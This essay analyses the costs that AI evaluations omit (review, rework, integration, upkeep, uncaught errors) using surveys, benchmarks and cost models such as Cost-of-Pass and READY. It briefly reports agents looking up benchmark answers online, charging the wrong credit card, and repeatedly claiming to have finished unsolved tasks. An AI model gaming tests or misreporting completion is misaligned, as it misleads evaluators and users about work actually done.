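In another widely quoted survey, S&P Global (2025) reported that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before putting them into use had risen from 17% to 42%. The average organisation dropped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works).

Dropping a trial is often sensible. A company that spends $5,000 to learn that a $60,000 integration wouldn't pay for itself has avoided a much larger loss. The failure rate can also rise while the number of successes grows. If a company goes from dropping two of ten trials to dropping 20 of 40, its failure rate rises from 20% to 50%, but its successes increase from eight to 20.

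In ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a survey by a consultancy, 31% of companies' priority AI uses were in full production, twice the share a year earlier. Only one in four projects was achieving the return on growth that the company had expected. High costs could explain the shortfall, but the expectations could equally have been too high.

Abandonment rates would be better evidence on omitted costs if the surveys recorded why each project ended and how much the company had spent. S&P Global found that 29% of organisations named budget limits as a significant challenge, and a similar share named confidence in accuracy. Those answers describe organisations' general difficulties, so they don't show how many trials had a good model but failed because of integration and upkeep costs.

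### Companies that use AI most

OpenAI has fewer obstacles to using AI than almost any other company. It makes the models, its researchers can program, and much of their work is already in software that agents can use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

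Under the cost condition, an agent with a 46% chance of success on a three-hour task saves an average of 83 minutes, so handing the task over saves staff time only if review and other human work take less than that. The limit is 142 minutes at a 79% chance of success and 45 minutes at 25%. At GDPval's ratio of review time to working time, review would take 49 minutes, so handing over the serving code would lose a little time and handing over the monitoring would save a lot. OpenAI's researchers may well check work faster, especially if a program can test it. They also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rates don't describe all their work.

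Running the agents is expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In mid-August, according to Gear Live (2026), the median for researchers using coding agents was just over $600 a day, and a tenth of them used more than $7,000. Suppose another company paid list prices for a researcher who costs it $1 million a year. The researcher's output would have to rise by 60% to cover the AI bill. OpenAI pays only for the computing, though it could otherwise sell that capacity to customers.

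Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Research would have gone about four times as fast if each of those days had been worth as much as a researcher's, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they were. The Rundown AI notes that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help. The charts of success rates also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, when the true rate may be as low as 40%.

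Epoch AI used the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to estimate how much the company's engineers produce. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each change accepted into the official version. It then took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code.

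| Quarter | Contributor-days | Work worth 12 hours or more | Work worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could do more than 24 hours of work in a day without help, so the last column suggests that AI contributes a lot on some days. The first quarter is a poor baseline for comparison because it covers only 101 contributor-days, two of which reached 24 hours. The rise since the second half of 2025 is based on much more data.

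The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the typical change, the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend could also be too steep if AI-written code has become longer and looks like more work than it is. Epoch told the models to judge difficulty, not length, but had no record of the actual times to check the estimates against.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. If an engineer adds a feature only because an agent can write it in ten minutes, the feature may be worth much less than the three days it would have taken by hand.

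These figures come closer to the acceptance rate than a benchmark score does, because every change became part of the product. But they measure a team's output and leave out most of the labour behind it. The estimates exclude time for code review and meetings, and they don't show how long the engineers themselves worked.

### Why the measured effects are small

Suppose half of a firm's staff use AI and each saves 3% of their working time. The firm gains 1.5% in usable hours, but its sales per employee rise by only 0.4%. Staff may have spent the rest of the saved time checking output and maintaining the system, which would be an omitted cost. They may instead have taken longer breaks or worked more slowly. The data may also be misleading, because people overestimate the time they save or because better work hasn't yet led to higher sales. Low adoption also limits the gain in hours, which would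 double if everyone used AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared heavy users of AI with light ones and found no effect on pay even among daily users, so low adoption alone can't explain their result. Low adoption could still explain much of what executives report, since people spend few hours with AI and many firms pay little for it.

Low adoption can result from the costs that evaluations omit. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of the firms that gave reasons for not investing in AI considered the technology too immature, and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. A firm that rejects AI because preparation would cost too much is counted as a non-user, and nobody records the cost that deterred it.

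The support-centre study is the strongest evidence that workers did not spend the saved time resting, because it counted finished work and found that they resolved 15% more issues per hour. The Danish survey answers also suggest this, but they are less reliable because people may not like to admit to longer breaks, and "more time on the same tasks" could include working more slowly.

The factory study shows omitted costs most clearly because researchers had records of staff, equipment and stock as well as output. The study lets researchers distinguish real losses from low adoption and, to some extent, from errors in the statistics. But a factory that rebuilds its production has much more to change than an office that starts using a chatbot. METR's trials timed developers on whole tasks, so the results include the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's work, but not the costs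 to the rest of the organisation.

Surveys of executives can't separate the four explanations, because an answer of "no effect" fits all of them. The Danish data may eventually help separate them. If the researchers obtain company accounts for 2023 and later, they can check whether workplaces that encouraged chatbots had higher sales per employee. Higher sales with unchanged pay would mean that the gains went to owners or customers. If neither sales nor pay rose, the researchers would still need to know how many hours everyone in the workplace, including people who didn't use chatbots, had spent on review, integration and upkeep. The 2024 survey included a question about people's new tasks, but its published results don't give the hours spent on them.

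## Whether these costs shrink as AI improves

Most of the studies of organisations cover AI from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the omitted costs will last, as premise 4 claims. A critic can accept every cost these studies report and still expect the gap between evaluations and real automation to close. People are also expensive to employ, the price of AI is falling, AI can take over some of the integration and checking, and companies can reorganise work so that it needs less of both.

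### What a person costs besides wages

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, by Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), models an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after adjusting for risk. A person's cost includes pay and skill, plus the risk of mistakes, absence and resignation. An AI agent's cost includes a share of its development costs, its running costs, and the risk that it is unreliable, breaks rules or harms the organisation's reputation. The paper is purely theoretical, but the principle is sound, and a comparison that includes the cost of reviewing and supervising AI should include the same costs for human work.

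In GDPval, the $361 that Patwardhan and colleagues use for human work covers only the professional's own time. Suppose each piece of human work also takes $86 of a supervisor's time to check, including work that a person redoes after rejecting GPT-5's version.

| Per task | Human work unchecked | Human work checked |
|---|---|---|
| Professional working alone | $361 | $447 |
| Running GPT-5 | $0.76 | $0.76 |
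| Reviewing its output | $86 | $86 |
| Redoing the 61% of outputs that people reject | $220 | $273 |
| Total with GPT-5 | $307 | $359 |
| GPT-5's cost advantage | 1.18× | 1.24× |

The saving per task rises from $54 to $88. The increase is only 39% of the $86 because the company avoids paying for human work and its check only when it accepts the model's output. The correction therefore matters more for better models. At GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9%, it raises the cost advantage from about 2.5 to 2.8 times. Human work can also fail the check, and if one in ten pieces had to be redone, GPT-5's advantage would be 1.27 times.

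If hiring, training and benefits add 30% to the hourly cost of both professionals and reviewers, GPT-5's cost advantage stays at 1.18 times. The saving rises from $54 to about $70, but only if the company avoids those added expenses. A department that needs 11% less of its professionals' time may still have to recruit and train the same number of them.

A fair comparison has an entry on both sides for each kind of cost.

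| | If a person does the task | If AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Recruiting and training, repeated when people leave | Integration |
| The work itself | Pay, benefits and workspace | Run cost |
| Judging results | Second checks | Review |
| Rejected work | Redoing it | Retrying, or having a person redo it |
| Oversight | Managing staff and covering absences | Supervision and covering outages |
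| Changing rules and software | Retraining | Maintenance |
| Uncaught errors | Expected loss | Expected loss |

The table should include only costs that change when the company hands the task to AI, which excludes a licence for accounting software that both the clerk and the agent need. Volume affects the comparison because a company pays for recruitment and training again with each new employee. If demand grew from 1,000 GDPval tasks a year to 10,000, a company relying on people alone would have to recruit about 30 more professionals, while one with a working AI system would already have paid for most of the integration.

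### How fast the price of AI is falling

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling thirteenfold a year. Its researchers took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, roughly 725 times less.

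Prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which brings them to about a thirteenth of their starting level after a year. They fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The economist Alex Tabarrok is more enthusiastic, and stresses in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that models are becoming cheaper as well as smarter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious rate of decline, at least fourfold a year, from better hardware and more efficient methods. Even at that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

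*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and Zhu estimates that the price per token for a given quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval, about 10% to 59%). Zhu's index didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. The estimates differ partly because Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a set score, while Zhu's index covers list prices for models of all abilities. Some models also use far more tokens than others for the same task. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data.

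For a GDPval task, it hardly matters which estimate is right, because running GPT-5 accounts for only 76 cents of the $307 total. A thirteenfold price cut would save 70 cents. Run costs are also small for image recognition. In their study of partial automation, Li and colleagues deliberately chose a high estimate of run costs by assuming that a worker makes one decision every second, and they still describe these costs as relatively small.

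### When an agent works for hours

Run costs matter much more when an agent works on one task for hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty scientific analysis or building a program that behaves like an existing one. Attempts cost an average of $48 at list prices. GPT-6 Astra nearly or fully completed 37 tasks, the most of any model, but it cost $397 per attempt and $838 per task solved.

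With a run cost of $397 and GDPval's review cost of $86, using AI on a $361 task would lose money even if people accepted every output. At Astra's 48% success rate, trying the model would save money only on tasks that cost more than about $1,000 to do by hand, or nearly 19 hours of a professional's time at GDPval's average wage.

Much of this spending is avoidable. Between 83% and 99% of each model's bill went to tasks it never solved. The agents resend the growing record of their work at every step, so the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending and the first for 18%. Astra found 34 of its solutions in the first hour. If its spending followed the average pattern, stopping every attempt after an hour would have cut the cost per solved task to about $160. The estimates also leave out the discounts that providers give for resending the same text.

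The table shows how the run cost would change if performance stayed the same and prices kept falling at each estimated rate for two more years.

| Yearly price fall | Astra's run, now $397 | GDPval task with GPT-5, now $306.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | $143 | $306.48 |
| Fourfold (*From AGI to ASI*) | $25 | $306.26 |
| Thirteenfold (Roodman and Bye) | $2.35 | $306.21 |

If Epoch's rate applies to long agent runs, their cost will soon be trivial too. But companies rarely keep performance the same. They move to better models and give them longer tasks, so they can pay more even as prices fall. GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly $21 a task on the first version of the benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), and $68 on the second, which has more tasks and allows twice as much time.

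In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether costs are growing along with the length of the tasks that agents can do. If tasks become three times as long and runs three times as expensive, AI still costs the same fraction of what human work costs. That fraction rises only if run costs grow faster than task length. This may happen where a company needs the whole job done, because *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that the token costs of computer-use agents rose steeply as they approached full completion. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A cheaper model may be good enough for those tasks, but the calculation should then use that model's acceptance rate.

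### Letting AI do the integration and checking

Falling prices would matter far more if AI could replace the human hours in the other terms of the cost condition. Coding agents can already do some of the work of integration. In 30 of the tasks set by Li, Li and colleagues, an agent sees how a working scientific program behaves in six scenarios, but not the program itself. It must write a program that also gives the right results in three hidden scenarios. An engineer faces a similar problem when connecting an agent to an old, undocumented system. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30 tasks, in a median of 26 minutes. It also solved all five tasks in document and data processing.

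If agents like this halved the $60,000 integration cost in the invoice example, the larger company would break even after about 11,500 invoices instead of 23,000. The smaller company, with 5,000 invoices a year, would still lose money unless AI also cut upkeep from $30,000 a year to less than $14,500.

Upkeep consists largely of finding and fixing faults, and the agents were weaker at this. The benchmark has 23 tasks in which an agent must diagnose and repair a broken analysis. Twelve of these were not solved by any model. Across the whole benchmark, every model scored below about a fifth of the available marks on nine tasks, and eight of those were repair tasks. Results were better for ordinary software, where at least one model solved every task. An agent may therefore be able to fix a broken connection to the ledger well before it can work out why the monthly totals are wrong.

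The agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. The test software checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished an average of 24 times. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. That percentage is higher than the share of runs that failed, because failing runs made repeated claims. Having a person check all 24 claims, at GDPval's figure of $86 each, would cost about $2,000 for a task that the agent never completed.

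Even thorough self-checking leaves many errors. Instructions from Patwardhan and colleagues raised the share of runs in which GPT-5 visually inspected its files from 15% to 97%, but most of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a model produces 100 wrong outputs and each of two AI reviewers misses 20 of them. About four errors get past both reviewers if their misses are unrelated, but all 20 do if the misses come from the same misunderstanding. Each reviewer catches 80% of errors in both cases, so testing them separately would not show which case applies.

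When one model both does the work and writes the test for it, the work and the test are especially likely to share errors. If the model misreads the company's rule on freight charges, it will probably build the same misreading into the test. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 5 did so much worse on AppSci-Bench's invoice task when it had to write its own tests. Having another developer's model review the work may help, but two models can still misread the same ambiguous instruction.

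The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that giving the agent the simulated result of each design it proposed was one of the most effective ways to reduce running costs. A simulation can expose a bad circuit even if every model rates it as good. But labour was the largest cost in the study, because people had to write and calibrate a separate checking program for each new type of task.

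A company pays for review on every task, but a checking program turns part of that expense into a one-time integration cost. A program that takes a professional 40 hours to write would cost about $2,100 at GDPval's average wage, as much as 25 reviews. That is good value for a company with thousands of similar tasks, but poor value for varied work. Some qualities, such as whether a legal brief is persuasive, also can't be fully judged by a program. The usefulness of automated checks fits the evidence from coding agents, which maintained their own code about as well as human code when their code had passed all the earlier tests.

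### Changing the work to suit AI

Most evaluations give AI one attempt at a task designed for a person, but a company can give the system more time, have a person finish incomplete work, or change the task.

In Li, Li and colleagues' tests, 42% of solutions came after the first hour, so more time made a large difference. Counting only full passes also leaves out useful work. On the 30 tasks that involved reproducing a program, the average score was 0.221 when only full passes counted and 0.653 with credit for partial progress. A person who took over might finish some of these programs quickly, though the higher score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was done.

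Companies can choose a slightly worse result at a much lower price. On one group of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at $89.90 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Neither comparison includes the cost of human review. If the weaker output takes two hours longer to check, the cost of the reviewer's extra time cancels most or all of the saving.

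Larger gains may come from reorganising the work, as they did when factory owners rearranged their machines around electric motors. Banerjee and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, AI can make it cheapest for an organisation to remove a layer of managers, a saving that a test of individual tasks can't measure.

The invoice example shows why such gains need careful comparison. Suppose the larger company pays small invoices, 60% of the total, without anyone checking them. It no longer pays for review or redone work on these invoices, but uncaught errors cost it an average of $0.50 per invoice. The cost of a small invoice falls from $4.00 to $2.70, and the average for all invoices falls to $3.22.

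But the company could make the same change without AI. If a clerk could enter an unchecked invoice for $2 instead of the usual $6, the average cost of human work would fall to $3.60 an invoice. AI would then save $0.38 an invoice, compared with $2.00 before the change. These figures are invented, but they show how a company can credit AI with savings that come mostly from dropping a rule. Other changes depend on AI. For instance, an agent could compare every invoice with the supplier's full contract, which few companies could afford to have clerks do.

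### The steps that still need a person

The remaining human steps limit the total gain, no matter how little time or money the automated steps take. Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 minutes of staff time, with 80 spent reading the file and drafting a decision, and 20 spent phoning the customer and approving the payment. If AI cuts the 80 minutes to zero, the claim still takes 20 minutes, so the gain is at most fivefold.

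In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl.

| Speed-up of the automated 80% | Minutes per claim | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 60 | 1.7× |
| 10× | 28 | 3.6× |
| 100× | 20.8 | 4.8× |
| Free and instant | 20 | 5× |

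Making AI a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves only about seven more minutes. If someone must also spend ten minutes reviewing the AI's draft, the claim takes at least 30 minutes and the maximum speedup falls to 3.3 times. Review time in GDPval sets a similar limit. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the same reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even if automation transforms everything else.

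Waiting time can fall by an even smaller proportion than labour. If each claim waits three days for a manager's signature, saving 80 minutes of work hardly changes when the customer gets paid. A fivefold gain in labour productivity is still very large. The same staff could handle five times as many claims, and the insurer might lower its prices or accept customers whose small policies were previously not worth the work.

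The insurer can also raise the limit by removing human steps. If half the claims needed no phone call or approval, the average human time would fall to ten minutes and the gain could reach tenfold. Before removing these steps, the insurer would need to know how often the AI makes a serious mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no serious mistakes. It could keep the human steps for the first 3,000 claims to do this, which would take 1,000 hours of staff time, and it might have to repeat at least part of the check when it changed models.

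## Evaluations that count the whole cost

Several research groups have proposed evaluations that cover more of the cost condition than a success rate does. The simplest add only the run cost, M.

### Accuracy beside dollars

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent five times on 164 programming problems and plotted its accuracy against the fees for its model. An agent is worth considering only if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. The agents that meet this condition form the *Pareto frontier*. A company can also send half its tasks to each of two agents, which gives it the average of their accuracies at the average of their costs.

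*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On a scientific data analysis benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Paying for more reasoning lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

They also used AI to search the agents' logs. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had charged the wrong credit card when booking flights. In a success rate, a wrong charge counts as one failed task, but a company would have to refund the customer and might lose their business. That loss is part of L, which the leaderboard doesn't put a price on.

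The project itself required integration and maintenance work. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team built shared software for it. Several agents stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models. Some providers also replaced a model without changing its name or telling anyone. A company using these agents would face the same problems, but the leaderboard's dollar figures include only the cost of running the agents.

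### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and accuracy in one number. The cost-of-pass is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $2 per correct answer, while one that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the first model needs 20 attempts on average.

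Erol and colleagues compare models with people by estimating what an expert would charge for each problem and assuming that the expert nearly always gets it right. They then take the cheaper option, model or expert, for each problem. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B available and $2.03 with o3-mini. These averages, like the savings measure in the Remote Labor Index, assume that the buyer knows in advance which problems the model can solve.

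Cost-of-pass works well when checking is free, for example when a program can confirm that a set of numbers solves an equation. Otherwise, someone has to pay to check which attempts passed, and one accepted result costs (M + R)/w, as in the GDPval calculation. With GPT-5's figures, that is $222, while cost-of-pass, M/w, is $1.95, which leaves out more than 99% of the expense.

An extreme case is a program that guesses at random on a four-option exam. If each guess costs $0.0001, its cost-of-pass is $0.0004, which few real models could beat. But the program is useless to a buyer who can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

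The omission can also lead engineers to choose the wrong system. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports the cost of having AI critics check an agent's work, including the revisions that follow. The table adds two calculations to the paper's results. The second includes a hypothetical charge of $10 for a person to review each output.

| Automatic checking | Accuracy | Run cost | Cost-of-pass | Cost per correct result with $10 review |
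|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | $0.75 | $16.70 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $0.93 | $16.17 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | $0.94 | $16.14 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $1.16 | $16.29 |

The lightest checking has the lowest cost-of-pass, but it is the most expensive option once human review is included. Extra computing is worth paying for here because it leaves the reviewer fewer failures to read. However, the differences in accuracy are small and vary by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

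Miscounting successes also distorts the result. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* describes a circuit whose electrical distortion appeared to be a few per cent on a standard summary measure but was about 41% when calculated from the full recording. An evaluator who trusted the summary would have counted a failed design as a success. The study therefore recalculates results independently of the agent. It also recommends that any published cost per solved task be accompanied by the cost of failures and the rule for discarding invalid runs.

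Some frameworks written for companies still use this kind of ratio. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes one such framework, CLEAR, which covers cost, latency, efficacy, assurance (security and compliance with policy) and reliability. Its cost measure includes computing but not staff time. Its reliability measure is more useful because it is based on how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success at each attempt would do so only 6% of the time.

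Mehta's own results are hard to trust. One agent scores higher for eight successes in a row (72.8%) than for a single success (70.3%), although the text describes a drop. The paper also states that CLEAR predicts success in production, but the evidence is a correlation between CLEAR scores and 15 experts' ratings of whether agents were ready to use.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists five measures of spending on models and agents, including cost-of-pass. Costa, who works for an IT services company, also notes that a firm using three AI suppliers needs three security reviews and three data agreements. The five measures leave out these integration and upkeep costs.

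### Adding the people who check

*ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, includes staff time. It multiplies the number of human checks on a task by their average length and the reviewer's hourly cost, then adds the expected cost of rework. With invented figures, three 15-minute checks at $80 an hour cost $60, and a 20% chance of two hours' rework adds $32. Estimating rework this way is more realistic than assuming a person redoes every rejected output in full. But the model has no separate entry for planning, so the estimate would leave out the $80 cost of an hour spent writing the agent's instructions.

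The user of such a model still has to find out how long the checks take. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and agents, and assumes that reviewing a change takes about as much effort as fixing a bug. It bases the agents' abilities on benchmark leaderboards, which it acknowledges probably overstate those abilities. A simulation like this can show how the best mix of staff and agents depends on the effort of review, but it provides no evidence of how much effort review takes.

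### READY and the choice of what to review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate an agent together with the people who check it. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. An organisation using their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, first decides how often the final result must be right. The evaluators then look for the cheapest way to reach this target using human reviewers.

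The case study is an audit of hospital records. The agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", cites its evidence, and states its confidence as a percentage.

The *oversight policy* is the rule that decides when a person gets involved. In this study it is a confidence threshold: the hospital accepts verdicts at or above it and sends the rest to a clinician. If c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and a_h the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

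reliability = c·a + (1−c)·a_h

The chosen threshold let 70.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts through without clinician review, and about 84% of those were right. Chatrath and colleagues assume clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right, so reliability is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

The operating cost per case is

k_m + k_h(1−c)

where k_m is the cost of running the agent and k_h the cost of having a person review and resolve one case. A higher threshold sends more cases to clinicians and so costs more. It makes the accepted verdicts more reliable only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

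A threshold often does worse on new cases than on the cases used to choose it, so Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 cases at random into two halves. They chose each threshold on the first half, aiming five percentage points above the target, and then tested it unchanged on the second. A policy passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with the five-point margin and 46% passed without it. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% reliability against a target of 76%, with only 10.9% of cases needing review, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

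The study covered 16 systems, each a model with its agent software. Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference comes from how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Between a right verdict and a wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 systems, how well confidence did this had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer can tell little from a system's success rate about how much review it will need. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and no threshold short of reviewing every case reached the target.

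The paper gives no prices, so the table below uses invented ones: $1 to run the agent, $30 for a clinician to handle a case with or without the agent's help, and $50 for the harm done by each wrong verdict. It assumes that clinicians working alone are also right 90% of the time, so L includes only errors beyond that 10%. Integration costs $60,000 and upkeep costs $30,000 a year, as in the invoice example. The table covers 5,000 audits a year for five years.

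| Per case | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Human review | $8.88 | $11.76 |
| READY's operating cost | $9.88 | $12.76 |
| Extra uncaught errors | $2.20 | $3.60 |
| Integration and upkeep | $8.40 | $8.40 |
| End-to-end cost | $20.48 | $24.76 |
| Clinician alone | $30.00 | $30.00 |

Two systems with nearly equal benchmark scores differ by $2.88 a case in operating cost, or $14,400 a year. Running GPT-5.4 for free would not close that gap. The costs outside READY's formula have a larger effect, cutting the saving with Sonnet 5 from about $20 a case to less than $10. A hospital with only 2,000 audits a year would lose about $3 on each.

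The assumed success rate of reviewers also has a large effect. If clinicians resolve only 80% of the cases they receive, they must review 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's. Assuming a constant rate is probably too generous, because the threshold sends clinicians the harder cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still pass, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare its own clinicians' success rate with these figures before buying.

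The gap between the two systems also depends on the target and on what counts as success. At the 80% target, the systems needed review of 59.2% and 41.6% of cases, respectively. At the 76% target, they needed review of 46.9% and 41.6% if a verdict also had to be free of serious procedural faults to count as a success.

A 76% success target is low for work that matters. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. At the invented prices, that would cost at least $28 a case and leave almost no saving. No policy could exceed 90% success, because the study assumes reviewers are right 90% of the time. Better agents would need less review, and the study doesn't include the newest models.

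Using READY adds some integration and upkeep costs. Someone has to establish the right answers for the test cases, which would cost $22,500 for 750 cases at $30 each. When the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the evaluators have to run the agent again and repeat the test. Chatrath and colleagues exclude monitoring after launch from the method.

The case study covers only reviews that happen after the agent has finished. When people step in partway, their decisions change what the agent does next, so evaluators have to run or simulate each supervision policy separately. In their study of purchasing records, Pal and Bhattacharya calculate the cost of this kind of supervision with a formula that assigns one cost to each automatic step, a higher cost to each human intervention, and a penalty to each wrong automatic step.

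They leave the prices to the user. Letting the simulated agent act when its uncertainty is below two bits, instead of 1.5, saves 0.76 interventions per case and adds roughly 0.4 wrong steps. The looser rule is therefore worth using only if a wrong step costs less than about twice as much as an intervention. That might be true of a wrong step that delays a delivery, but not of one that pays the wrong supplier.

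### From system efficiency to organisational value

Salman and colleagues name all the missing costs in a three-level scheme. *Technical capability* is whether the system reaches a result that someone can check. *System efficiency* covers the computing, time and money it uses. *Organisational value* is whether work still improves when the organisation counts setup, supervision, correction, integration, maintenance and the harm from errors.

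Their own experiment covers only the first two levels. It compares two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, both using the old model GPT-4o mini. Each system completed six of 23 tasks, but OpenClaw took about three times as long and used about 19 times as much memory. On 18 tasks, NanoBot did at least as well with no more time or memory. On ten of those, however, both systems failed, and NanoBot just used less time or memory. Including these ten tasks in an efficiency score would count that difference as a saving, even though somebody still had to do the work.

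| Proposal | Run cost (M) | Review and rejected work | Uncaught errors (L) | Integration and upkeep (I, U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Measured | Omitted | Examples found, no price | Omitted |
| Erol and colleagues | Measured | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Mehta | Measured | Omitted | Policy violations counted, no price | Omitted |
| Chatrath and colleagues | In the formula, no prices given | Share reviewed measured, reviewers' success assumed | Rate estimated, price optional | Omitted |
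| Pal and Bhattacharya | User supplies the price | Interventions simulated, user supplies the price | Wrong steps simulated, user supplies the price | Omitted |
| Salman and colleagues | Time and memory measured | Listed, not measured | Listed, not measured | Listed, not measured |

Measuring the last column requires records from a working organisation. Neither METR's trials nor the customer-support study included those costs.

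*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a firm paid people $7,806 a month to rate its agents' work. This is only one part of upkeep, and it excludes the time engineers spent acting on what the raters found. By September 2026, the firm was receiving 428 fewer support tickets a month about interviews than its earlier pattern predicted. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the rating programme must have caused at least about 18% of that drop to pay for itself. At $25 a ticket, it must have caused at least 73%. The firm had no comparison group, so its records can't show how much of the drop came from the programme.

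### A trial that logs every hour

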